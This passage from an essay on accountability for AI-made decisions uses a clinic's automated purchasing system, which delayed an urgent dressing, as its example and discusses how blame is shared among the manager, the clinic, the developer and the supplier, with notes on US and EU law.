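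The law also classifies things differently for different purposes. In 2016, the American road safety regulator told Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" under certain vehicle standards, because the car would have no human driver. Courts in maritime cases have long allowed people to sue a ship. These practices don't show that a car or a ship has intentions, and for the same reason the comparison with laboratory equipment doesn't show that an AI system lacks them.

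But rules like these affect the people involved. If a hospital can't blame its software in court, it has a reason to find out what the software is doing.

### Who should answer for the clinic's late delivery?

Suppose the item that arrived late was a special dressing, and a patient's wound became infected while the ward waited for it. The manager, the clinic as an organisation, the developer and the supplier all contributed, and each had some obligation to prevent this kind of harm. Who is to blame depends on what an investigation finds.

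| | Blame is likely if | Blame is unlikely if |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | They knew that the system favoured low prices, but let it order urgent items and kept no reserve | They had excluded urgent items and someone changed the setting without telling them |
| Clinic | It rewarded the manager only for savings, or cut the staff who would have noticed the missing delivery | It had a sensible policy, enough staff and a reserve that would normally have lasted |
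| Developer | It knew that the system ignored records of late delivery and didn't warn buyers | It had tested the system well and explained its limits clearly |
| Supplier | It promised a date that it knew it couldn't meet | It gave an honest estimate and warned the clinic as soon as there was a delay |

Several of the findings in the middle column could be true at once. If the developer hid a fault and the manager ignored three late deliveries in a row, the developer's dishonesty would not excuse the manager's neglect. Each would be to blame for something different, and the patient would have a complaint against both.

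The clinic should answer to the patient first, whatever the investigation finds. The patient came to the clinic for treatment and has probably never heard of the developer or the supplier. The clinic took on a duty to look after its patients, and it kept that duty when it delegated the purchasing. Starting with the clinic avoids Kiener's dilemma, because it is not arbitrary to start with the only party that had promised to care for the patient. The clinic can then try to recover its costs from the developer or the supplier under its contracts. If a flood had closed the only road and everyone had done their job, nobody would be to blame, but the clinic would still owe the patient an explanation and treatment for the infection.

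The law would support parts of this. A clinic in California could not defend itself by saying the AI acted autonomously, though it could present evidence of the supplier's fault. In the European Union, the patient might have a claim against the developer if a defect in newly released software caused the infection. The clinic could not use the directive to recover what it spent on couriers.

The purchasing system is not to blame, but its decisions still need an explanation. Suppose its records show that it interpreted "not affecting care" as allowing a three-day delay for any item. The manager should answer for leaving the condition vague, and the developer for selling a system that settled the question when it could have asked. Their shares of the blame depend on how easy the problem was to foresee. A manager in the first week with a new system could reasonably expect it to ask about something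 so important, but would have a much weaker excuse after a year of watching it guess.
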